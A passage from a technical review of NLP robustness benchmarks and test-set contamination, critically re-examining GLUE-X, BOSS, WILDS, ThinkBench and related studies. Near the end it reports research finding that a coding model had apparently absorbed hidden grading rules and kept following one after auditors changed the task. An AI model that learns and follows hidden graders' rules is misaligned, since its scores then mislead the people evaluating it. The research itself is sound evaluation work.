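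| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Grammar Test | 37.9 | 59.0 |

The paper reports using 15 OOD data sets, but it lists 14 different ones in 16 pairings. It tests 19 fine-tuned models and two prompted models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned models had an average relative drop of 20.05%. ELECTRA-large fell from 89.18 to 74.62, a relative drop of 16.3%.

People averaged 80.14 on the OOD data. (The introduction to the 2022 preprint by Yang and colleagues gives 81.3, but the results in both versions give 80.14.) To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave annotators instructions and a few ID examples, then asked them to label 1,000 items from each OOD data set.

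The human scores also give a rough idea of how much harder the OOD data are. People's scores fell by 7.0 points, from 87.1, while ELECTRA-large's fell by 14.6. If harder items and noisier labels caused the entire human drop, they could account for about half of the model's drop. The true share may be lower, because a new domain can confuse people too.

The 5.5-point gap between people and ELECTRA-large is weaker evidence than it looks. It shrinks to 3.3 points without CoLA, which is scored with a correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. People outscored every fine-tuned model on five tasks, but the human scores on three of those (RTE, MRPC and QQP) were still being adjusted, according to a footnote.

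GLUE-X also shows why the size of the drop is a poor basis for choosing a model. T5-small fell from 80.4 to 65.4, and XLNet-large from 86.8 to 69.7. T5-small ranks as more robust because its relative drop is smaller (18.6% against 19.7%), but XLNet-large scores over 4 points higher on the OOD data. A classifier that guessed at random would have almost no drop. The bank should compare candidates by their accuracy on emails, and use the drop only to judge how far to trust a model's chat results.

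A model can have high OOD accuracy while using different evidence from a person. Yang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the words that justified each sentiment label and compared these with the words that most influenced the models. RoBERTa-large had the third-best OOD score in the suite but the lowest overlap with the annotators' words, with an F1 of 11.5%. ELECTRA-small, which has about 1/26 as many parameters, had the highest overlap, at 20.5%.

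### How BOSS chooses its test sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that most earlier OOD test sets were too easy, and that researchers had often picked them because they were popular. Their suite, BOSS, covers five tasks with four data sets each, one for training and three for OOD tests. It has three selection rules:

- The training set must be large and varied enough for a model to learn the task.
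- The data sets for a task must come from different sources and differ in content.
- The shift must be hard, in the sense that a model trained on the ID data does badly on the OOD data.

For sentiment analysis, the researchers chose Amazon reviews as the training set because it is large and covers 29 product categories. To apply the second rule, they measured the similarity of each pair of candidate data sets with SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model. SST and IMDB, which both contain film reviews, had a similarity of 84.62 out of 100, so including both would have tested much the same shift twice.

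They then trained a T5 model, a text-to-text language model from 2019, on the Amazon reviews. It scored 92.69% on IMDB, higher than its 90.94% on the Amazon test set, so IMDB failed the third rule. It scored 75.16% on SST, 49.90% on SemEval (a set of tweets), and 47.38% on DynaSent, whose creators had people and models work together to produce difficult sentences. Those three became the OOD test sets.

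The next table gives the results of ordinary fine-tuning for all five tasks. The scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two.

| Task | Training data | OOD test data | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon, 90.9% | DynaSent 47.4%, SemEval 49.9%, SST 75.2% | 37% |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments, 87.2% | AdvCivil 57.5%, Implicit Hate 63.8%, ToxiGen 68.8% | 27% |
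| Inference | MNLI, 89.4% | ANLI 36.2%, ContractNLI 37.1%, WANLI 63.3% | 49% |
| Finding names | FewNERD, 79.9% | CoNLL 69.1%, E-NER 48.0%, WNUT 45.5% | 32% |
| Answering questions from a passage | SQuAD, 93.1% | AdversarialQA 51.2%, NewsQA 63.8%, SearchQA 37.5% | 45% |

The model is DeBERTa-base for finding names and T5 for the other tasks. The preprint attributes the same sentiment scores to T5-large in one place and T5-base in another, so one label must be wrong.

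Some of these drops probably reflect differences in labelling. A tweet labelled neutral in SemEval may just state a fact, whereas a middling Amazon review labelled neutral usually mixes praise and complaint. A model that applied Amazon's meaning of "neutral" perfectly would still misclassify some of the tweets.

### Does the selection build in the drop?

An obvious objection to BOSS is that its third rule guarantees a large drop in accuracy, because the researchers kept the data sets on which their model failed and then reported its results on them. Putting IMDB back among the sentiment tests, for example, would raise the average OOD accuracy from 57% to 66%.

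Natural language inference allows a more direct comparison, because GLUE-X and BOSS both train models on MNLI and both include T5. In GLUE-X, T5-base averages 73.8% on the OOD sets and T5-large averages 76.4%. In BOSS, T5 averages 45.5%. Since the training data and the kind of model are the same, most of the gap of about 30 points must come from the choice of test sets. There is no agreed population of domains to average over, so neither figure can be treated as T5's overall robustness on inference.

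Yuan and colleagues chose hard shifts because easy ones leave better training methods little room to improve. Plain fine-tuning already scores 92.69% on IMDB, for example, and a benchmark made of such data sets would suggest that the problem is solved. The hard shifts are a good reason to prefer BOSS for comparing methods, but they don't justify using the size of the drop to forecast how the bank's classifier will perform on emails.

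Even comparisons between models can be biased if one of them was used to choose the test sets. If a data set was chosen because T5 did badly on it, some of its items may be hard for T5 but not for other models, which puts T5 at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in the selection. Choosing test sets with several unrelated models, and leaving those models out of the final ranking, would reduce this bias.

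The selection rule can also change what people mean by OOD. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which reuses BOSS's sentiment and toxicity data, counts a data set as OOD when a model trained on the ID data struggles with it, and does not investigate why. By that definition, IMDB is not OOD for a model trained on Amazon reviews, although film reviews and product reviews come from different sources. The definition also means that no model can generalise well to OOD data, because any data set it handled well would no longer count as OOD.

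Dimitriadis and colleagues openly chose difficult test data. They worked with tables instead of text and used a search algorithm to find regions of each data set that were progressively harder to predict when removed from the training data. They then compared two kinds of model on the 40 resulting splits, and one had a significantly smaller drop in performance. The size of either drop is a poor guide to ordinary use, since the search was designed to increase it, but the difference between the two is informative if the search did not favour one kind of model.

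### From ID accuracy to OOD accuracy

Developers would not need to label emails if they could predict a classifier's accuracy on emails from its accuracy on chat messages. In GLUE-X, such predictions work well on average. Across the 19 fine-tuned models, the correlation between the average ID score and the average OOD score is 0.96, and each extra point on ID data goes with about 1.2 more points on OOD data.

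The pattern is less reliable for individual tasks. On MRPC, models with better ID scores tended to have worse OOD scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that having few test samples could be the reason. The OOD sets for MRPC are large (over 400,000 pairs in one case), so if sample size is the reason, the problem must be in the ID scores. GLUE's validation set for MRPC has only about 400 pairs, so an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and most of the models score within a few points of one another.

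Yuan and colleagues studied the relationship in more detail. They fine-tuned models of different sizes, for different numbers of steps, with different amounts of data and with different numbers of adjustable parameters, and plotted OOD against ID performance for every pair of data sets. Most of the plots had one of three shapes:

- **A straight line.** OOD performance rises steadily with ID performance.
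- **A bent line.** OOD performance rises slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it. The researchers suggest that models pick up spurious correlations early in training and learn the task itself later.
- **A V.** OOD performance falls at first and then rises. This happened mainly in inference, where they suspect that models of middling ability learn a distracting task, such as checking whether two sentences share words, and that better models learn to ignore it.

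A developer forecasting from only the early part of a bent line would expect too little from further improvement, and one who saw only the left side of a V might wrongly conclude that improving the model makes it less robust. Neither could tell from ID data alone how far away the turning point was. The explanations are tentative because the plots show how accuracy changed, not what the models learned.

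A lasting inverse relationship is possible too, and the bank's fraud reports can show how. Suppose half the messages are fraud reports and half are balance requests. In the training data the word "urgent" points to the right answer in 90% of messages, and a year later it does so in only 10%. A classifier that ignores the word is right 80% of the time in both years. If the classifier relies on the word for a share w of the messages, its accuracy in percent is

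A_ID = 80 + 10w

A_OOD = 80 − 70w

Every point gained on ID data then comes with a loss of seven points on OOD data, and a developer who chose the model with the best ID accuracy would get the worst one for the following year.

BOSS contains one clearly inverse case, in which models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil. The researchers made AdvCivil by altering comments from Civil Comments to mislead a classifier. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models relied increasingly on spurious clues, which the alterations had removed.

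The different proportions of toxic comments in the two data sets may explain much of it instead. Two language models in the same paper did this task without fine-tuning. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores add up to about 100% on each data set, as we would expect if T0-3B called nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B called nearly every comment harmless. If so, about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic. A classifier that became more likely to answer "harmless" as it trained would then improve on Civil Comments and get worse on AdvCivil, even if it used no spurious clue in the wording. Reporting accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments would help distinguish the two explanations.

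### Five attempts to improve robustness

Yuan and colleagues tested five training methods that earlier papers had recommended for robustness. Each average below is the unweighted mean of a method's changes in score from plain fine-tuning across the OOD data sets. Data augmentation and the ensemble don't apply to finding names or answering questions, so their averages cover nine OOD data sets instead of 15.

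| Method | What it changes | OOD sets improved | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word embeddings during training | 9 of 15 | +0.9 |
| Label smoothing | Trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence | 7 of 15 | −0.2 |
| Focal loss | Gives more weight to examples the model finds hard | 8 of 15 | −0.4 |
| EDA (data augmentation) | Adds copies of the training texts with words replaced, inserted, moved or deleted | 2 of 9 | −1.3 |
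| Ensemble | Trains alongside a deliberately biased model, so that the main model learns something else | 1 of 9 | −10.5 |

The paper concludes that plain fine-tuning remains a strong baseline, and these figures support that. Some effects on single data sets were large, but they largely cancel out. EDA gained 9 points on ContractNLI and lost 17 on WANLI. Accuracy also fell sharply on the training tasks, from 89.4% to 65.6% on MNLI for EDA and from 90.9% to 50.7% on Amazon reviews for the ensemble. Drops that large suggest that something went wrong in training, so they are poor evidence about whether these methods help with distribution shifts.

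The toxicity results need particular caution. EDA's scores match those of plain fine-tuning to the second decimal place on all four toxicity data sets, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. Elsewhere in the preprint, the scores for plain fine-tuning are different:

| | Civil Comments (ID) | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, in the comparison of methods | 87.15% | 57.47% | 63.77% | 68.83% |
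| Plain fine-tuning, in the comparison with language models | 88.63% | 50.67% | 62.29% | 65.74% |
| FreeLB | 85.63% | 63.55% | 62.22% | 67.98% |
| Focal loss | 87.10% | 57.72% | 62.29% | 67.66% |
| Label smoothing | 86.65% | 57.84% | 62.66% | 67.98% |

If the second row is the true baseline, FreeLB raised accuracy on AdvCivil by 13 points and the other two methods raised it by 7, while all three lost accuracy on Civil Comments. FreeLB's average gain across the 15 OOD data sets would rise from 0.9 to 1.7 points, which is still modest, but the comparison would then understate how much the methods helped with toxicity detection.

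### Language models from 2023

BOSS also includes an early comparison of fine-tuned models with general-purpose language models. The results are dated, since text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo are OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, and current models are far more capable. Both models received a few ID examples in the prompt. Each cell gives the score on the ID test set and the average score over the three OOD test sets.

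| Task | Fine-tuned small model | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 / 57.5 | 84.6 / 73.7 | 87.8 / 72.5 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 / 59.6 | 78.2 / 68.3 | 60.2 / 70.4 |
| Inference | 89.4 / 45.5 | 71.2 / 53.2 | 68.1 / 49.5 |
| Finding names | 79.9 / 54.2 | 48.6 / 48.5 | 40.2 / 43.7 |
| Answering questions from a passage | 93.1 / 50.8 | 82.3 / 60.6 | 82.8 / 55.1 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on every ID test set, but the prompted language models had higher average OOD scores on every task except named entity recognition. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning when a developer has plenty of data from the right domain, and prompting a language model otherwise.

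The second half of that advice rests on biased test sets, since they were chosen partly because a fine-tuned T5 did poorly on them. At least four of the 15 OOD sets (DynaSent, ANLI, AdversarialQA and AdvCivil) also contain texts written or altered to fool a model. The language models' advantage would probably have been smaller on data sets such as IMDB, where T5 did well.

A drop is also hard to interpret for these models because they were not specifically trained on the ID data. For text-davinci-003, Amazon reviews and tweets were two test sets of different difficulty, and either may have been in its training data. When the researchers replaced the ID examples in the prompt with examples from the same source as the test, the model's score rose slightly on DynaSent but fell by 4 points on SemEval and 3 on SST. If the model had been more familiar with Amazon reviews than with the other domains,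 we might have expected examples from those domains to help more.

*Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) uses parts of BOSS to test language models whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) uses other data sets and assumes that they are OOD for the models it tests. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists BOSS as a test of how language models generalise. Unless a current model's developers can say what it was trained on, its BOSS score is best read as plain accuracy on 20 public data sets.

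### WILDS and the worst group

A new domain can be a separate data set or a part of the same one where the average hides the model's accuracy. WILDS, which Koh and colleagues released in 2021, covers shifts that occur in practice. Dimitriadis and colleagues say it includes medical images, satellite images and text.

One of its text tasks uses Civil Comments. It groups the comments by whether they are toxic and by which kind of people they mention, such as women or Muslims. Abusive comments often name such groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse and then flag a harmless comment about going to the mosque. To expose this, the benchmark reports worst-group accuracy:

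worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of A_g

where A_g is the accuracy on group g. This measure is much harder to satisfy than the average. If about 10% of the comments in BOSS's version of the data are toxic, a classifier that calls everything harmless would be about 90% accurate there, slightly better than the fine-tuned model. Its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, because it would be wrong about every toxic comment.

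Another text task is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review. The test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews, and the main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that accuracy is higher for about 90% of reviewers. The bank could similarly compute accuracy for each customer, since an average of 90% could hide a minority whom the assistant nearly always misunderstands.

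Worst-group accuracy can be low purely by chance. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in each of 16 separate groups and the test contains 100 comments from each. The lowest of the 16 measured accuracies will be about 85% on average, even though the classifier is equally accurate on every group. This effect is larger when groups are small, so a worst-group score should be reported with the group's size. A percentile is less sensitive to a single unlucky group. Worst-group accuracy also depends on researchers choosing the right groups, and the bank may not know in advance which of its customers write unusually.

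### Which test sets still challenge fine-tuned models

Test sets go out of date as models improve. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) went through 177 publications from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 combinations of training and test data, which they call splits. They then fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and averaged each result over three training runs.

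They judged an OOD split to be no longer useful if at least one model scored over 90% on the ID test data and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD data. Fourteen splits met this condition, and a small model was enough to meet it in most of them. On sentiment and inference, models had little room left to improve under ordinary changes of domain. Almost all the splits for paraphrase and for checking claims against evidence remained difficult, and no model in the study scored an F1 above 90% on answering questions about a passage and kept that level on OOD data.

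This criterion is nearly the reverse of the one in BOSS, which keeps a data set because one model fails on it. As a result, sentiment analysis looks nearly solved in the study by Gupta and colleagues but far from solved in BOSS, where T5 classified less than half of DynaSent correctly. In GLUE-X, ELECTRA-large averaged 94.7% on four collections of reviews, which suggests that those sets leave little room for improvement. None of these conclusions applies to sentiment analysis as a whole, because most of the easy sets contain reviews, while the hard ones in BOSS contain tweets and sentences chosen for their difficulty.

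Gupta and colleagues also looked at challenge sets such as HANS. For each one, they report the best score among the models that reached at least 85% on their in-distribution data.

| Challenge set | Task | Best score | Gap to the same model's ID score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual IMDB | Sentiment | 94.5% | 2.1 |
| Breaking NLI | Inference | 97.9% | −6.7 |
| HANS, one sentence contains the other as a run of words | Inference | 70.3% | 21.9 |
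| ANLI, third round | Inference | 49.6% | 42.5 |
| PAWS-QQP | Paraphrase | 50.9% | 42.2 |
| SQuAD-hard | Answering questions from a passage | 92.5% | 1.3 |
| NewsQA | Answering questions from a passage | 66.6% | 24.9 |

The paper also gives a best score of 98.9% for HANS as a whole. This must be a mistake, because it is the same as the best score on one of the three parts of HANS, and no model scored above 71.2% on either of the others.

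The models in the study are from 2023 or earlier, so more of the sets have probably become easy since then. A set that no longer distinguishes between the best models can still be useful to a bank that wants to run a very small model, which might fail where a larger one succeeds.

Gupta and colleagues tested models that decide whether two questions are duplicates with CheckList, a collection of simple tests of single abilities such as handling negation or synonyms. All the models scored over 89% on the standard test set, but each exceeded 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the 53 CheckList tests. Larger models generally did better, though accuracy on some tests fell by 10% or more from one size to the next.

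Better training data may help more than a larger model. The researchers trained T5-11B on WANLI, which they consider a higher-quality inference data set than MNLI or SNLI. The model's ID accuracy was only 78.3%, but it did well on every part of HANS and on two other challenge sets where models trained on the older data had done poorly. That figure is not directly comparable with the roughly 90% that models reach on MNLI, because WANLI's test questions may be harder.

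## Tests for models whose training data is unknown

Accuracy suites work when researchers know what a classifier trained on. Companies rarely disclose this for large language models, whose training text covers much of the public web. A test set from another domain may therefore be in-distribution for such a model, and the model may have trained on the test items themselves, a problem known as contamination. For example, BANKING77 has been online for years, so if the bank's new chatbot does well on it, the chatbot may understand customers, or it may have trained on those queries and their labels. The same doubt applies to language models' BOSS scores.

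Contamination is also a matter of degree, since training data can contain an exact copy of a test question, a reworded copy, or just many questions of the same type. Computer vision has the same problem. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six new image distortions because web-scraped training sets already contain the blur and compression artefacts used in older tests.

When a model's training data is unknown, benchmark builders use questions written after training ended, rewrite existing questions, generate new ones, or put questions in unusual styles. Other researchers study models whose training data they can search or control.

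### What a drop can mean

Suppose a model answers 80% of the old questions correctly, but only 68% of the rewritten versions. The rewriting may have removed wording the model had memorised, made the questions harder, or turned them into a kind of text the model handles badly.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. Researchers could rewrite some questions that are newer than the model, which it cannot have memorised. If rewriting lowers accuracy on those by only 7 points, lost memorisation accounts for about 5 of the original 12 points. Researchers could also give people the original and rewritten questions. If people's accuracy falls by 5 points, greater difficulty probably explains 5 of the remaining 7, which leaves 2 for the shift in distribution. These estimates assume that rewriting adds as much difficulty to old questions as to new ones, and as much for people as for models.

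### Questions written after training ended

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes multiple-choice questions about the news. It treats 855 questions from 2020 as ID and 263 from early 2023 as OOD, because GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021. Another version of the test adds "I don't know" as an option and counts that choice as a refusal.

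| Model | Extra option? | 2020: accuracy / refused / accuracy when answering | 2023: accuracy / refused / accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 73% / 16% / 87% | 44% / 36% / 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 70% / 14% / 81% | 32% / 51% / 65% |
| GPT-4 | No | 77% / 15% / 91% | 20% / 73% / 74% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 61% / 37% / 96% | 10% / 89% / 86% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 77% to 20%, but mostly because it refused to answer. As an OOD detector, it caught 73% of the 2023 questions and wrongly rejected 15% of the 2020 ones. The extra option raised both rates, much as a stricter threshold would. (The 86% in the last row comes from only 29 answers.)

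This drop mostly reflects missing facts, which a model can't infer however well it generalises. News questions are therefore a good test of whether a model declines to answer when it should, but a poor test of reasoning. They also go out of date, since a model trained after 2023 may know the answers.

Mathematics problems avoid the first difficulty because solving them requires no knowledge of recent events. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 74% of problems from the 1983–2023 editions of AIME, an American competition for high-school students, but only 50% of the 2024 problems, which the paper says appeared after the model's training data ended. Human contestants' median scores hardly changed. With only 30 problems from 2024, the 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But contestants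 practise on past papers too, so steady medians don't prove that the problems stayed equally hard.

### How ThinkBench rewrites questions

ThinkBench, which Huang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, combines a time split with rewriting. It starts from 728 public questions: 500 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 (AIME-500), the 30 from 2024, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each question is rewritten four times with the same correct answer, for 2,912 new versions in total.

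One version changes the scenario:

1. A language model proposes a new setting, and a second checks that the core of the problem can move to it.
2. Another model rewrites the question part by part, usually one sentence at a time.
3. A checker compares each new part with the original and with the parts already rewritten.
4. A final checker reviews the whole question. If it fails any check, the system tries again.

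For multiple-choice questions, the system also rewords some options and shuffles their order. The other three versions add noise. One has typing errors, and two have irrelevant text added, such as a random string of characters or "true is true".

In the paper's example, a problem about two real numbers becomes one about the growth rates of two plant species. The equation is unchanged, so a model can solve the problem by ignoring the plants. The new version changes the background of the question much more than the reasoning required to answer it.

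The OOD score for a question is

OOD score = ½ · (lowest score on the three noisy versions + score on the new scenario)

The next table gives the results for all 16 language models, as accuracy on the original questions followed by the OOD score.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50.0 / 48.4 | 74.2 / 65.9 | 68.4 / 63.8 |
| o1-mini | 56.7 / 60.0 | 86.4 / 75.3 | 59.2 / 56.4 |
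| o3-mini | 76.7 / 71.7 | 92.2 / 83.4 | 72.7 / 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 / 75.0 | 92.0 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 68.2 |
| s1.1-32B | 53.3 / 51.7 | 75.2 / 57.4 | 52.5 / 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 / 10.0 | 27.8 / 19.7 | 49.5 / 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.7 / 33.3 | 52.8 / 42.9 | 58.1 / 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0 / 18.4 | 43.2 / 34.1 | 53.6 / 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 26.7 / 21.7 | 53.6 / 43.0 | 44.9 / 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 / 16.7 | 42.4 / 31.8 | 38.8 / 38.3 |
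| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 / 1.7 | 13.2 / 8.7 | 20.4 / 17.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3 / 3.3 | 12.2 / 8.7 | 15.3 / 16.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.3 / 1.7 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 29.1 / 28.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 2.1 | 21.4 / 18.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.6 | 16.8 / 16.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 2.6 | 22.4 / 19.2 |

The paper's headline figures are average relative drops of 24.9% on AIME-500 and 11.8% on AIME 2024. These averages give very weak models as much weight as strong ones. Mixtral's 50% drop on AIME-500, for instance, was from six correct answers to three. In absolute terms, the average drop was 7.3 points on AIME-500 and 1.7 points on AIME 2024.

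### Does ThinkBench show memorisation?

Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drop on the older problems to leakage into the training data. The newer problems are the right kind of control because they were rewritten in the same way. If rewriting only made problems harder, the two drops should have been about equal.

The weakness is that AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. If a model's result changes on 10% of the problems, its measured drop has a standard error of about 6 points on AIME 2024, compared with 1.4 points on AIME-500. Averaging over models reduces this error less than it otherwise would, because they all answered the same problems. Several of the models also came out long after the 2024 competition and may have trained on its problems. GPQA's questions date from 2023, but the average relative drop on them was about 6%, smaller than on AIME 2024, so the type of question seems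 to matter as well as its age.

The scoring formula probably creates some of the drop. If a model always solves 50% of the problems and solves another 20% half the time, its accuracy on a single attempt is 60%. If it attempts each problem three times, with no change in wording, it will get all three attempts right on only 52.5% of the problems. Averaging this with an unaffected scenario score of 60% gives an OOD score of about 56%, nearly 4 points too low. The wording of an appendix could also be read as using the lowest of the three versions' overall accuracies, which would make this effect smaller. Running the original problems three times and scoring them the same way would show how much of the drop comes from the formula.

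Faulty rewrites could also contribute to the drop in scores. Three undergraduates checked the new versions of the 30 problems from 2024 and found that every answer was still correct. Nobody checked the AIME-500 versions, and 30 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. o3-mini's score fell by 7.4 points on the new scenarios. If 5% of the AIME-500 scenarios no longer matched their answers, that alone would lower its score by about 4.6 points.

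ThinkBench also tests four process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced 256 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the solution it rated best. The baseline used no reward model and took the most common answer among the 256 solutions.

| Selection method | AIME 2024, original / OOD | AIME-500, original / OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 16.7 / 13.3 | 52.4 / 46.4 |
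| Math-Shepherd | 23.3 / 23.3 | 52.8 / 45.8 |
| OpenR | 23.3 / 20.0 | 52.6 / 47.2 |
| Skywork | 20.0 / 23.3 | 58.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen | 30.0 / 30.0 | 53.8 / 47.6 |

All four reward models lost 5 to 8 points on AIME-500 and, on average, nothing on AIME 2024. Huang and colleagues take this as more evidence of leakage. But the reward models can only pick from solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B produces, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 6 points on AIME-500 without any reward model, so the drop is weak evidence of what the reward models had trained on.

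These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since. The two best solved 92% of the original AIME-500 problems, so scores on that half of the comparison are close to saturated.

### Old-fashioned styles

*DecodingTrust* tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on styles that should be rare on the web, because the styles in their training data are unknown. It rewrites 872 film reviews from SST-2 as Shakespearean English, biblical prose and Romantic poetry, then asks the models whether each review is positive or negative. It also rewrites the reviews as tweets for comparison, since the models surely trained on many tweets.

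| Version of the reviews | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Shakespearean words substituted | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Tweet | 81.0% | 90.6% |
| Romantic poetry | 69.3% | 85.8% |
| Shakespearean sentences | 64.6% | 83.1% |
| Biblical prose | 63.1% | 83.1% |

The tweets are a useful control because they went through the same kind of automatic paraphrasing. GPT-4 lost about 4 points on them and another 7 on biblical prose. The 4-point loss is only a rough estimate of the damage from paraphrasing itself, because an old-fashioned paraphrase might lose more of the reviewer's opinion. When the paraphraser always chose the most probable word, which keeps the text closer to the original meaning, GPT-3.5 scored 80.1% on the Shakespearean sentences instead of 64.6%. Asking people to label the paraphrases would show how many still express the original opinion.

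A second experiment suggests that style caused some of the drop. GPT-3.5 scored 67.7% on the Shakespearean sentences when the prompt included eight example reviews in ordinary English, and 74.2% when the examples were Shakespearean. Examples can't restore an opinion that the paraphraser removed, so the extra 6.5 points probably came from familiarity with the style. GPT-4 gained only 1 point. These results are outdated, but the same method could test whether a current chatbot understands the bank's slang messages.

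### Changed tests for newer models

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) combines rewording with a search for contamination. The researchers scanned 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and classified 13.8% as contaminated. When they reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, six models lost an average of 7.0 points. The largest losses, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics, which also had high contamination rates.

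That match supports the explanation that the models had memorised answers, but it doesn't rule out that the indirect wording made the questions harder. With 100 questions spread over six subjects, a loss of 19.8 points is only about three questions per model. The researchers estimated that contamination added 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the category, so something else probably contributed to the loss in law and ethics. Indirect wording may be especially confusing in subjects where answers depend on exact terms. The measured contamination rate also depends heavily on the method. A test of the models' behaviour flagged 72.5% of cases on average, about five times the rate from the text scan.

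Tests of coding agents show larger drops in recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a replication of MaxxBench, which takes 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The replication does not measure whether the changed tasks are harder. A useful control would be to have programmers attempt both versions, or to test a capable model older than the original benchmark.

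The same paper has more direct evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in Terminal-Bench, another test for agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but specifies no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges from the hidden grading test. Across 66 tasks, an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in 34 of the model's lists, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these rules might be guesses, since choral textbooks give typical vocal ranges. But guessing is a poor explanation for the result of an earlier audit, in which the model kept following such a rule after the auditors edited the task to contradict it.

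### Searching for the test items

Researchers can also look for memorised items without changing the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models before training as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them continue generating text past the answer. If the output contained another complete test question with its official answer, the paper counted that question as leaked.

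ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one solution. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but none of MATH-500. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. Exact copies this long are nearly conclusive evidence of contamination. Their absence is much weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, since a model can benefit from training on a question without reproducing it.

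The paper then recalculates each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four. This adjustment doesn't measure how much memorisation raised the score, because it also marks down questions the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, falls from 100% to 3.7% because only 6 of the 164 problems had not leaked, and it solved all 6. On GSM8K, the published figures imply an accuracy of about 86% on the items that didn't leak and 92% on those that did. This comparison shows that the fall in ERNIE's average mostly reflects the number of leaked items, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because the unleaked items may also have been in the training data.

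*LingGym* (2025), which tests reasoning about little-studied languages, used an easier check for prior exposure. It withheld the linguistic information needed to answer each question, and all the models still scored above the 25% expected from guessing. Prior exposure could explain this, but so could clues in the answer options.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on how much contamination can raise scores. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A second copy, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of those benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. A third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Since extensive clean training raised scores more than contamination did, a high score alone is poor evidence of contamination.

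### Reworded copies in open training data

Olmo 3 is unusual among language models because its developers published its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the web-scale text from the first stage. They used embeddings to find training texts similar to benchmark test items, then had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item.

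They found reworded copies of at least 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of simpler ones. Standard filters look for shared strings of words. All the filters they tried, combined, removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces copies and 0.6% of the MBPP copies. A company that filters its training data in good faith can therefore still leave most reworded copies in it.

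Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by training Olmo 3 on copies of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems such as murder mysteries. They used TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, as a control.

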